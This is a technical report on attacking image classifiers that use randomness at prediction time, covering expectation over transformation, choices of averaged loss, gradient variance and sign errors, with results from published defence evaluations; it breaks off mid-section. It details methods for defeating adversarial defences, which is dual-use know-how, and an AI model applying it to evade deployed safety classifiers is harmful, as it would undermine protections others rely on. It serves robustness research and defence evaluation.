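# Estimating gradients to attack classifiers that answer at random

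## Why random answers make gradients hard to follow

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In images, the attacker usually shifts each pixel's brightness by a few levels, too little for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences since the first reports around 2013. Evaluators usually test a defence with full access to the model and measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, which is lower when the attack is stronger.

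Most of these tests rely on the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error would grow if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker uses it to alter the image in ways that increase the error. Some defences add randomness at prediction time, so the same image gives a different gradient at every call. An evaluator who trusts any one of those gradients may conclude that the defence is more robust than it is. The remedy is to estimate the underlying gradient despite the noise, and estimates vary in their accuracy and in how much computation they need.

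### Following a gradient uphill

The attacker first needs a loss, a number that rises as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer. One common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Another is the margin loss, the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. Logits are the raw class scores that the model turns into probabilities. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.

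Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the reference attack. It starts from a random point within the allowed range around the original image and repeats one update:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255 and took 20 steps of 2 levels. It reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on attacked images, from 87.3% to 45.8%.

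The update uses the gradient's sign because the constraint lets each pixel move by at most ε. For small moves δ, the loss changes by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where g is the gradient. Each term depends on only one pixel, so the loss rises most when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, however small that gradient is. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this fact in a one-step attack that changed the label GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph. Under a limit on the total squared change, the best direction is instead the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

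Mądry and colleagues also had a practical reason for taking sign steps, which make the step size easier to choose. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a defence whose PGD code had left out the sign. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a margin loss. The gap would normally be a few points. The cross-entropy gradient can shrink to a hundred-thousandth or less when the classifier is confident, so the unsigned steps hardly moved the image.

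Taking the sign discards the gradient's magnitude, though, so a pixel whose gradient is barely above zero changes as much as one whose gradient is large. This matters a good deal when the gradient is noisy.

### Classifiers that draw random numbers

A stochastic classifier draws random numbers at prediction time, and its output for a fixed input depends on them. A draw is one sample of those numbers, together with the output and gradient it produces. The attacker knows the weights and the distribution of the random numbers, but cannot know which numbers the defence will draw when it classifies the finished image.

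A defence can add randomness to the input or inside the network. Xie and colleagues (2018) proposed rescaling a 299 × 299 input image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side, then padding it with zeros at a random position to fill a 331 × 331 frame. That makes 12,528 combinations of size and position. Stochastic activation pruning, from Dhillon and colleagues (2018), works inside the network. It sets some activations in each layer to zero at random, with odds that depend on their magnitude, and scales up the rest.

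Such a classifier also needs a decision rule, which turns one or more draws into a label. A classifier that uses random resizing can label the image from a single draw. Mixup inference, a defence that blends the input with randomly chosen other images, averages the logits over up to 15 blends. A classifier can also take a majority vote. The rule can be unreliable when it uses few draws. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomised classifier that mislabelled unaltered test images 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image until the classifier mislabelled it. Accuracy on a single image is therefore a probability, and some evaluators apply a stricter test of the attack, such as requiring ten wrong answers in ten tries.

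### The gradient of an average

The attacker cannot know which random draw the classifier will use, so a sensible target is the average over all draws. This idea came from outside the study of defences. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles, where the randomness came from the camera's viewpoint, the lighting and the noise. They optimised the average log-probability of a chosen wrong class over a distribution of such transformations, sampling transformations at each step, and called the method expectation over transformation (EOT). Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints and a turtle in only two.

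Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned the same method on randomised defences. Write L(x, θ) for the loss on image x when the defence draws the random numbers θ. The method rests on one identity:

∇ₓ E[L(x, θ)] = E[∇ₓ L(x, θ)]

The left side is the gradient of the average loss, which the attacker wants. The right side is the average of the gradients of single draws, which the attacker can approximate by sampling θ₁, …, θₙ and computing

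ĝ = (1/n) · ( ∇ₓ L(x, θ₁) + … + ∇ₓ L(x, θₙ) )

With random resizing, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the single-draw gradients, because the average is a weighted sum of 12,528 terms and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. With continuous noise, the sum becomes an integral, and moving the gradient inside it requires two conditions. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019), a survey of such estimators, discusses both. First, the distribution of θ must not depend on x. If it did, changing the image would also change the probability of each draw, and the single-draw gradients would omit that effect. Second, for a given θ, the output must vary smoothly enough with x. It can have kinks, like those in ordinary network layers, but not jumps. A classifier that returned only a label would have a zero gradient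 on nearly every draw, even if its average label changed with the image.

Random resizing meets both conditions. The strongest attack in the paper that proposed this defence had left 32.8% accuracy, and its authors had dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as computationally impossible. EOT brought accuracy to 0.0% with changes of at most 0.031 per colour value (about 8 levels in 256), even when an attack counted as a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Activation pruning fits the conditions less well, because the odds of dropping an activation depend on the image. Athalye and colleagues still cut its accuracy to 9% at a limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, using 10 draws per step. Averaging was not the only reason, since they also had to repair a division by near-zero numbers that made the gradients explode.

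### A two-number example

A classifier with only two inputs is enough to show what the noise does. Let its margin loss be (w + θ)·x, where w = (1, 0.1) and θ is a pair of independent standard normal numbers, drawn afresh at each call. The average loss is w·x, so the gradient the attacker wants is w itself, and the correct sign step raises both inputs. What the attacker sees on each call is w + θ. Five draws might look like this:

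| Draw | θ | Gradient w + θ | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.6, 0.9) | (0.4, 1.0) | +, + |
| 2 | (0.4, −1.3) | (1.4, −1.2) | +, − |
| 3 | (−1.5, 0.2) | (−0.5, 0.3) | −, + |
| 4 | (1.1, −1.0) | (2.1, −0.9) | +, − |
| 5 | (0.3, −0.3) | (1.3, −0.2) | +, − |
| Mean | (−0.06, −0.30) | (0.94, −0.20) | +, − |

Only the first draw has both signs right. The mean is close to the true slope for the first input but still has the wrong sign for the second.

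The bias of an estimator like this mean is the difference between its average over all possible draws and the gradient of the attacker's objective. Here the bias is zero because θ averages to zero. The estimator's variance measures how much it scatters from one set of draws to the next. In each coordinate, the variance is 1 for a single draw and 1/n for the mean of n independent draws. With five draws, the typical error is 1/√5, or about 0.45, which is tolerable when the slope is 1 but is more than four times a slope of 0.1. Using more draws reduces the variance but does not change any bias.

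Lowering the variance takes more computation. Throughout this report, the amount of computation is the number of gradients computed, which equals attack steps multiplied by draws per step. A hundred steps with five draws each require 500 gradient computations, the same as 500 steps with one draw each.

Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimators because these allow guarantees that an optimisation will converge. Those guarantees do not carry over directly to PGD, which takes the sign of the estimate before stepping. In the example, a single draw gives the right sign for the first input 84% of the time and for the second only 54%. The sign step therefore averages (0.68, 0.08) over many draws, while the correct step is (1, 1). The step is biased even though the gradient estimate is unbiased, and the shortfall is largest where the slope is small.

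This hardly matters with two inputs, because the second contributes little to the loss, but in an image many small slopes add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If one had a slope of 1 and the rest had slopes of 0.1, the small slopes would account for 307.1 of every 308.1 units of possible increase in the loss.

### What to climb and how to measure the slope

An attacker chooses an objective and an estimator separately. The objective is the function the attacker wants to raise, such as the average margin loss w·x in the example. It is a deterministic function of the image, and choosing it includes deciding whether to average losses, probabilities or logits. The estimator is the procedure that approximates the objective's gradient from random draws. "Using EOT" can refer to either choice, and an evaluation can get one right and the other wrong.

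An attack can fail because it optimizes the wrong objective, as happened with a detector from Roth and colleagues (2019). The detector adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits move too much. Roth and colleagues tested it against PGD with EOT, which had little success, and reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the attack failed because the usual loss drives the classifier to abnormally high confidence, which the detector picks up. Averaging over more draws of the noise would only have given a more precise gradient of the wrong function. Tramèr and colleagues instead matched the logits of an ordinary image from another class. The version of the detector with one noise source then caught 17% of attacks when they did not average over the noise, and 0% when they added EOT.

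The original attack on ME-Net overstated the defence's robustness because its gradient estimates were too noisy. ME-Net, from Yang and colleagues (2019), deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The reconstruction has no usable gradient, so attackers treat it as the identity function on the backward pass, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the original attack, which used one random draw at each of 200 steps, and found 35% robust accuracy. Averaging the gradient over 40 random masks per step reduced this to 15%, and reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50% to 32%. Yang and colleagues had run their attack from many random starting points, but restarting does not make the gradients in each run any less noisy.

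Based on a third case, Tramèr and colleagues advise averaging the gradient over n queries at each step rather than averaging the results of n failed attacks. In the two-number example, suppose an attacker runs a large number of one-step attacks, each on a single draw, and averages the resulting perturbations. The average is ε·(0.68, 0.08), which raises the mean margin by 0.69ε. If the attacker instead averages the same gradients first and then takes the sign, the perturbation is ε·(1, 1), which raises the mean margin by 1.1ε.

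The third case was mixup inference. The original evaluation averaged finished adversarial examples from separate PGD runs and reported roughly 57% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran 50 steps of PGD through the whole blending procedure, drawing as many new blends at each step as the defence uses to classify, and reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The underlying network scores 42.5% without the defence, so the defence gave almost no advantage. Because the two attacks differed in more than the averaging, the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Tramèr and colleagues stopped there because the blending takes a lot of computation, but they thought more steps or repetitions would probably lower the accuracy further.

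## Averaging losses, probabilities or logits

An attacker who takes several draws at each step has to combine them into one gradient. Each draw yields logits, the logits yield probabilities, and the probability of the true class yields a loss, so there are three places to take the average. Write zᵢ for the logits of draw i, pᵢ for the probability it gives the true class, and Σ for the sum over n draws. The three objectives are:

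- mean cross-entropy: (1/n) · Σ −log pᵢ
- cross-entropy of the mean probability: −log( (1/n) · Σ pᵢ )
- loss on the mean logits: ℓ( (1/n) · Σ zᵢ ), where ℓ is cross-entropy or the margin loss

EOT usually means using the mean cross-entropy over random draws as the objective, and the gradient of that mean is the average of the single-draw gradients. The mean-probability objective matches the decision rule of a defence that averages probabilities before choosing a label. The mean-logit objective matches a defence that averages logits, such as mixup inference.

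### The weight on each draw

With two classes, the margin loss mᵢ of draw i is the wrong class's logit minus the true class's, and the true class's probability is pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^mᵢ). A small rise in mᵢ raises −log pᵢ by (1 − pᵢ) times as much and lowers pᵢ by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) times as much. The gradient of every objective is therefore a weighted sum of the same margin gradients ∇mᵢ, with different weights for each objective. In the table, p̄ is the mean probability and p* is the probability computed from the mean logits.

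| Objective | Weight on ∇mᵢ | Draws with p = 0.9 and 0.1 | Draws with p = 0.99 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-entropy | (1 − pᵢ)/n | 0.05 and 0.45 | 0.005 and 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy of mean probability | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(n·p̄) | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.007 and 0.168 |
| Cross-entropy on mean logits | (1 − p*)/n | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.046 and 0.046 |
| Margin loss on mean logits | 1/n | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

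A sign step depends only on the proportions between the weights, so 0.09 and 0.09 give the same step as 0.25 and 0.25.

If the true class has probability 0.9 on one draw and 0.1 on another, the classifier is right on the first and wrong on the second, and mean cross-entropy gives nine-tenths of the weight to the second. Lowering the second probability from 0.1 to 0.001 nearly triples mean cross-entropy, from 1.20 to 3.51, but reduces the mean probability of the true class by only 0.05. Lowering the first from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the mean probability by 0.10 but raises mean cross-entropy only to 1.33.

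In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) advise attackers to use the loss of the average prediction instead of the average of the individual losses, at least when the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is. Because of this convexity, mean cross-entropy is an upper bound on the cross-entropy of the mean probability. A mean-loss attack can therefore waste effort by raising the bound without raising the cross-entropy of the mean probability, though this doesn't prove that the attack is weaker on every image.

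Averaging probabilities weights each draw's logit gradient by p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and close to zero near 0 and 1. A draw at 0.99 therefore gets about 4% of the weight of a draw at 0.5. This is efficient if flipping the draws near 0.5 is enough to change the label, but less efficient if the confident draws must eventually move too.

Most attacks begin at an image that the classifier gets right with high confidence on nearly every draw. If nine of ten draws give the true class a probability of 0.999 and the tenth gives it 0.9, the tenth gets 92% of the weight under mean cross-entropy and 91% under the mean-probability objective. If the margin gradients are independent and equally noisy, a weighted average with weights wᵢ is as noisy as a plain average of (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ² draws. This comes to 1.2 draws for both objectives, so averaging ten gradients reduces the noise only slightly.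 Averaging the logits weights all ten margin gradients equally, which gives the full noise reduction of ten draws.

Equal weights also have a drawback, because logits have no upper limit and one draw can dominate the mean. If three draws have margins of 20, −2 and −2, the mean margin is 5.3 and the attack appears to have succeeded. But the true class still has a mean probability of 0.59 and ranks first in two of the three draws, so a defence that averages probabilities or takes a vote still gives the right label.

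With one draw per step, the two-class objectives all give the same sign step, because each gradient is ∇m times a positive number. The choice of objective matters only with two or more draws.

### Bias from averaging first

Averaging before taking a logarithm introduces a bias. The attacker wants to raise −log μ, where μ is the true-class probability averaged over all possible draws, but can compute only −log p̂, where p̂ is the average over n draws. Expanding the logarithm around μ gives

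−log p̂ ≈ −log μ − (p̂ − μ)/μ + (p̂ − μ)²/(2μ²)

The middle term averages to zero. The last term averages to Var(p)/(2nμ²), because the variance of p̂ is Var(p)/n. The estimated loss is therefore too high on average, by an amount that halves when the number of draws doubles. If p is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, then μ is 0.5, Var(p) is 0.16, and the bias is about 0.32/n, or 0.03 with ten draws. The approximation is poor for a single draw, where the exact bias is 0.51. In that case p̂ equals p, so the estimated loss averages to the mean cross-entropy.

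This bias is harmless for many attacks. The gradient of −log p̂ is −∇p̂/p̂, where −∇p̂ is an unbiased estimate of −∇μ. Dividing by the positive number p̂ changes the estimate's length but not its direction, so a sign step or a step scaled to a fixed length is the same as it would be without the logarithm. The bias can matter when an attack adds up raw gradients from several steps, because steps with a low p̂ then count for more.

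*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) states that the margin loss on mean logits has unbiased gradient estimates because the loss is linear. This holds only while the same wrong class has the highest logit among the wrong classes, because the loss takes a maximum over them and a maximum is not linear. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1.5 on each of two draws, while wrong class A has logits of 2 and 0 and wrong class B has 0 and 2. The margin is +0.5 on each draw, so the classifier is wrong both times. Both wrong classes have a mean logit of 1, so the margin on the mean logits is −0.5 and the classifier is correct.

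The attacker picks the runner-up from a sample and can pick the wrong one, in which case the gradient raises the logit of that class instead of the true runner-up's. If the mean logits of two wrong classes differ by 0.5, and their difference on a single draw has a standard deviation of 1, one draw picks the wrong runner-up 31% of the time and an average of ten draws picks it 6% of the time. Choosing one wrong class in advance removes the maximum and makes the estimate unbiased. Sitawarin and colleagues tried this targeted attack against the defence described below, and it left 59.69% robust accuracy, compared with 58.26% for the untargeted attack. The shifting runner-up therefore probably weakens the attack only slightly, though the comparison is not clean, because a fixed target also rules out wrong classes that might be easier to reach.

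### Two estimators for smoothed classifiers

An unbiased estimator can be much worse than a biased one. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied randomized smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the label a base network gives them most often. The noise makes it possible to prove that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the label.

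Salman and colleagues chose the mean-probability objective and warned against confusing it with mean cross-entropy. The mean-probability objective measures the smoothed classifier's own output, whereas an attacker who maximises mean cross-entropy looks for an image that fools the base network despite the noise. Salman and colleagues call the distinction crucial in practice, but they give no side-by-side numbers. They rely instead on a finding by Cohen and colleagues, whose smoothing method they built on, that attacks on mean cross-entropy were ineffective.

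They did compare two ways of estimating the gradient of the mean-probability objective. The plug-in estimator averages the probabilities of n noisy copies, takes the logarithm and differentiates the result, with the bias derived above. The alternative avoids differentiating the network altogether. If the noise δᵢ has standard deviation σ, the gradient of the mean true-class probability is approximately

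(1/n) · Σ (δᵢ/σ²) · pᵢ

This estimator is unbiased, needs no backward pass, and works even if the network returns only a label. Salman and colleagues nevertheless got their strongest attacks from the plug-in estimator. They found the gradient-free one "quite weak" and suspected that its variance was too high.

A rough calculation supports them. They prove that the gradient of a probability smoothed with unit noise has a length of at most √(2/π), which becomes about 0.8/σ for noise of size σ. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, a single noise vector divided by σ² has a length of about 55/σ. If p is close to 1, the average of 128 draws still has noise of length about 4.9/σ, roughly six times the longest possible gradient. The plug-in estimator avoids this problem because it differentiates the network, which gives the attacker each pixel's effect on the output.

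With a single draw, however, even the plug-in attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network without noise. This fits the fact that the mean-probability objective is the same as mean cross-entropy when there is only one probability to average.

### A test on random image changes

Sitawarin and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of the objectives. They attacked a tuned version of Barrage of Random Transforms, a defence that Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019. For each draw, the defence picks 14 of 18 types of image change, such as blurring, added noise, flipping and JPEG compression. It then applies them one after another in random order, with random strengths, and skips some at random. A single network classifies the altered copies. The defence averages the network's probabilities over 20 draws and returns the class with the highest average.

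They tested it on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 16 out of 255. The defence labelled 89.04% of the unaltered images correctly. Each attack produced its altered images once, and the defence classified them ten times with fresh random numbers. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Attack | 50 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 10 draws | 800 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 5 draws | 200 steps, 10 draws (second run) | 200 steps, 20 draws |
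|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-entropy | 82.34 | 73.36 | 71.70 | 74.81 | 74.46 | 76.06 |
| Cross-entropy of mean probability | 82.37 | 71.05 | 65.06 | 73.82 | 70.71 | 68.51 |
| Margin loss on mean logits | 80.67 | 66.11 | 58.26 | 70.67 | 66.59 | 62.48 |

The objectives perform almost equally well after 50 steps, but the gaps between them widen with more computation. With 200 steps of five draws each (1,000 gradient computations), the attack using the margin loss on mean logits lowered accuracy to 70.67%. The mean-loss attack did no better with 8,000 gradient computations. More draws per step strengthened the other two attacks, but accuracy under the mean-loss attack was slightly higher with 20 draws than with five.

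That slight rise is probably noise. Sitawarin and colleagues ran the setting of 200 steps and ten draws twice, and the mean-loss results differ by 1.1 points. Their 95% confidence intervals, mostly around half a point, account only for the defence's randomness at the final classification, not for the randomness in the attack's own draws or the choice of 1,000 images. It is fair to read the figures as showing no improvement from more draws, but they don't show that extra draws hurt.

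The comparison is also seriously confounded, because every attack in the table except mean cross-entropy used one order of transformations for all the draws in a step. When Sitawarin and colleagues made only that change to the mean cross-entropy attack, robust accuracy fell from 70.79% to 51.44%. That 19-point drop exceeds the 13-point gap between the top and bottom rows at 800 steps, and 51.44% is lower than any figure in the table. The top row is therefore weak evidence of how the objectives rank. The runs may have differed in length, so the result doesn't show that mean cross-entropy is the best objective.

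The other two rows share the fixed order, so they are easier to compare. The margin loss on mean logits was stronger at every setting, by 1.7 to 6.8 points, but the rows still differ in both the loss and where the attacker averages. Sitawarin and colleagues also report that cross-entropy on mean logits was among the strongest attacks throughout, which suggests that averaging the logits matters more than the choice between cross-entropy and margin. This defence averages probabilities, so copying its decision rule did not give the strongest attack.

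Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the ranking to variance. They took the signs of single-draw gradients and measured the variance of each pixel's sign across draws, on a scale from 0 (all draws agree) to 1 (plus and minus are equally common). Of the three objectives, the margin loss had the lowest variance and mean cross-entropy the highest, at 0.97. If all pixels behaved alike, a score of 0.97 would mean that each showed its more common sign on only 59% of draws.

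This measurement cannot distinguish mean cross-entropy from the cross-entropy of the mean probability, however, because they are the same function for a single draw. The difference in variance between them must have another cause, most likely the fixed order. The lower variance of the margin loss is better evidence, since the margin loss and cross-entropy differ on a single draw when there are more than two classes.

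Another change to the attack supports the idea that agreement between draws matters. Sitawarin and colleagues treated each draw as a separate model and borrowed four techniques for making adversarial examples transfer between models. Only the skip gradient method helped at every setting. It applies to networks with skip connections, which bypass each block, and it halves the gradient that flows through the blocks relative to the bypass. The resulting gradient is deliberately wrong for the network, but it varies less between draws. At 800 steps, the method lowered robust accuracy from 58.26% to 51.68%.

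The size of these gains depends on the dataset. On Imagenette, accuracy was 70.79% under the mean-loss attack and 6.34% under their complete attack, which also used a different optimiser. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding accuracies were 33.83% and 29.91%.

### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian neural network, the weights are random. Training produces a probability distribution over weights instead of a single setting, and the network averages its class probabilities over weights sampled from that distribution. Several papers had claimed that this makes these networks naturally robust, and Feng and colleagues examined the code for four of those papers.

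The largest discrepancy was with Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022), who had averaged single-draw gradients. For networks whose weights were sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method, they reported 97.0% robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after 40 steps of PGD. Feng and colleagues found 2.19%. For networks trained with a faster approximation, the reported figure was 93.8%, and Feng and colleagues found 0.07%.

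Those collapses don't isolate the effect of changing the objective, because Feng and colleagues fixed three faults at once. They replaced the averaged gradients with the gradient of the loss on the mean probability. They rescaled very large logits, which had caused numerical overflow and left many images with a gradient of zero. They also removed a second softmax. Softmax turns logits into probabilities, and the attack code had applied it to outputs that were already probabilities. With ten classes, the extra softmax limits the true-class value to between 0.09 and 0.23, however confident the network is.

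Two more cases have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues (2021) followed the gradient of one randomly chosen network instead of the average prediction. With changes limited to 0.16 per pixel on MNIST, a 15-step attack left 11.38% accuracy. Feng and colleagues reduced this to 4.22%, but they also changed the attack's other settings to match common practice. Code from Wicker and colleagues (2021) combined averaged gradients with the double softmax and gave about 40% accuracy on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Feng and colleagues expect about 6% once the code is fixed. The evidence from Bayesian networks is consistent with the advice to average before taking the loss, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from doing so.

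### What attack software averages

An evaluator who uses a ready-made attack also adopts its objective. The EOT attack in torchattacks, a Python library, uses the mean cross-entropy objective, since it computes the cross-entropy of each draw, adds up the gradients and takes the sign of the sum. By default it takes two draws at each of ten steps, for a total of 20 gradient computations, while the longest runs in Sitawarin and colleagues' table used 8,000.

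CleverHans, another attack library, takes logits and applies softmax itself. Smith and Gal (2018) passed it a Bayesian model that returned probabilities, so the model's outputs went through softmax twice. Feng and colleagues solved this problem by rewriting the loss to accept probabilities. A wrapper around the model can also solve it by averaging each class's probability over n draws and returning the logarithms of the averages. Softmax turns those logarithms back into the mean probabilities, so an attack that takes logits then raises the cross-entropy of the mean probability. If the wrapper returns mean logits instead, the attack optimizes the mean-logit objective.

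Averaging does not help much if the attack stops too early. AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks for ordinary classifiers, usually stops attacking an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong. A single wrong answer can therefore end the search at an image that the defence would get right on most other draws. Sitawarin and colleagues ran AutoAttack with ten draws per gradient on their Imagenette defence and measured 85.46% robust accuracy. With AutoAttack's mode for randomised classifiers and 20 draws, they measured 88.62%, almost the accuracy on unaltered images.

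### A random choice among a few models

An attacker can compute every average exactly when a defence has only a few possible random draws. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot and colleagues (2020) proposed such a defence, which picks one of two networks at random for each image. They trained the first network adversarially and the second on adversarial examples made against the first. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8 levels, they reported 55% robust accuracy for the mixture and 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

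*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that an attack could miss easy adversarial examples even without sampling noise. The attack used the exact average over the networks, since the probability of each was known. Randomized ensembles are therefore useful for testing the objective alone, with the variance at zero.

The failure can occur with just two linear models. Suppose the defence picks each with probability one half, and the attacker may move the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to two separate pixels. The first model's margin is δ₁ − 0.9 and the second's is δ₂ − 0.9, and a model is fooled when its margin is positive. Moving the first pixel by 1 fools the first model and cuts the average accuracy to 50%. An attack on the mean loss splits the movement equally, so each pixel moves by 0.71. Both margins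 are then −0.19, and the average accuracy stays at 100%.

More steps or restarts would not help, because the equal split has a higher mean cross-entropy (0.60) than the perturbation that fools one model (0.54). Maximizing the mean margin or the mean wrong-class probability fails too, because the equal split is also higher on both (−0.19 against −0.40, and 0.45 against 0.41). The two papers differ on what Pinot and colleagues averaged in their attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag describe it as using the expected loss, while Pinot and colleagues write in a footnote that averaging logits works better than averaging the loss. In the linear example, neither version finds the perturbation that works.

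Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, targets one network at a time. In each iteration, it goes through the networks from most to least probable, finds the smallest perturbation that would fool each one, and adds a step in that direction to the current perturbation. It keeps the result only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise. On CIFAR-10 with a pair of small networks, robust accuracy was 61.10% under PGD on the expected loss and 40.71% under ARC. The adversarially trained network alone kept 45.66%, so choosing between the networks at random made the defence weaker.

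Random restarts gave direct evidence against using the expected loss as the attack objective. Dbouk and Shanbhag ran PGD from ten random starting points and kept the result with the highest expected loss. Robust accuracy rose slightly, from 62.80% with one random start to 62.95% with ten, so finding a higher expected loss did not produce a better attack.

The gap was larger when the networks had less in common. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each withstood about 87% of the attacks made against the others but none of those made against itself. Choosing among them at random gave 43.36% accuracy under PGD and 14.88% under ARC. A step of ARC takes more computation than a step of PGD because it needs the gradient of every class's logit for every network, or about ten backward passes per network on CIFAR-10. But ARC remained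 the stronger attack when Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the number of steps, so the extra computation is unlikely to explain the difference.

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. It proposes instead minimising the highest accuracy among the classifiers. Finding the best such attack is NP-hard in general, even for linear two-class models, once the number of models grows with the size of the input. ARC's search is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation.

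### Defences that vote

Randomized smoothing and the original Barrage of Random Transforms take a majority vote, so each draw contributes only a label. A label has no usable gradient, so the attacker needs a smooth substitute. Salman and colleagues multiply the logits by a number β before applying softmax. As β grows, the top class's probability in each draw approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so each class's mean probability approaches its share of the votes. The usual mean-probability objective is the case β = 1, so it is a smoothed count of votes. Mean cross-entropy is not a smoothed count, because it keeps rising as the classifier grows more confident in its wrong answer on a draw it already misclassifies.

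A large β approximates the vote more closely but makes the objective harder to optimize with gradients. If the classifier gets two draws right, with margins of −2.2 and −0.2, the draw at −0.2 gets 2.8 times the weight of the other at β = 1 and more than a hundred million times the weight at β = 10. At β = 10, the attacker therefore learns almost nothing about how to move the more confident draw. Salman and colleagues expected this trade-off and left open whether a larger β would strengthen the attack in practice.

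The pair of linear models shows both effects. At β = 1 the mean wrong-class probability is higher for the equal split, which fools neither model. At β = 10 it is 0.13 for the equal split and 0.37 for the perturbation that fools one model, so the objective ranks them correctly. But the two slopes are still equal at the unaltered image, so an attack that starts there moves both pixels together. It needs a random start, or a method that tries the models one at a time, to reach the better perturbation.

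## How many draws a single step needs

The attacker estimates the gradient of any objective from a limited number of draws at each step. If single draws scatter around a slope g with variance σ², the mean of n independent draws has variance σ²/n. This is because adding the draws multiplies the variance by n, and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n². The typical error is σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

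### The chance of a wrong sign

A sign step depends only on whether each estimated slope is above or below zero. With Gaussian noise, the chance of a wrong sign is

q = Φ( −√n · |g| / σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z. A coordinate with the wrong sign lowers the loss by as much as it should have raised it, so its average contribution is |g|(1 − 2q) times the step size.

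The table applies this to the two slopes of the running example, with σ = 1. For the earlier image with one slope of 1 and 3,071 slopes of 0.1, the last column gives the average rise in the loss as a share of the rise from a step with every sign right.

| Draws per step | Wrong sign, slope 1 | Wrong sign, slope 0.1 | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 46% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 38% | 25% |
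| 100 | almost never | 16% | 68% |

Reducing the weak slope's error to 5% would take 271 draws, but a step can make useful progress long before most of its signs are reliable. While the noise is much larger than the slope, a step's progress grows roughly with √n, so ten times as many draws give about three times the progress. The additional draws use computation that could go to more steps instead.

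Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) apply the same reasoning in *signSGD* to training networks, where each update uses only the sign of a noisy gradient. They prove that for any unbiased noise with finite variance, the chance of a wrong sign is at most σ/(√n·|g|). For the weak slope, this bound is uninformative up to 100 draws because it is at least 1. At 100 draws, the bound equals 1, while the Gaussian figure is 16%.

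They also derived a tighter bound for noise that is symmetric with a single peak. With S = √n·|g|/σ, the chance of getting the slope's sign wrong is at most 1/2 − S/(2√3) when S is below about 1.15, and at most 2/(9S²) above that. For the weak slope, the bound is 47%, 41% and 21% at 1, 10 and 100 draws, close to the Gaussian values.

This theory doesn't give a minimum number of draws per step. The main convergence theorem in *signSGD* uses as many draws per step as there are steps, so a 100-step run would need 10,000 gradient computations. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) proves a convergence rate with one draw per step, if the noise is symmetric with a single peak and the step size shrinks as the planned number of steps grows. Neither theorem includes PGD's projection back into the allowed range.

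### Averaging before or after the sign

An attacker can take the sign of the mean gradient across draws, or take the sign of each draw's gradient and use the majority sign at each pixel. With an odd number of draws, the majority sign is the sign of the median gradient at that pixel, so the choice is between the mean and the median.

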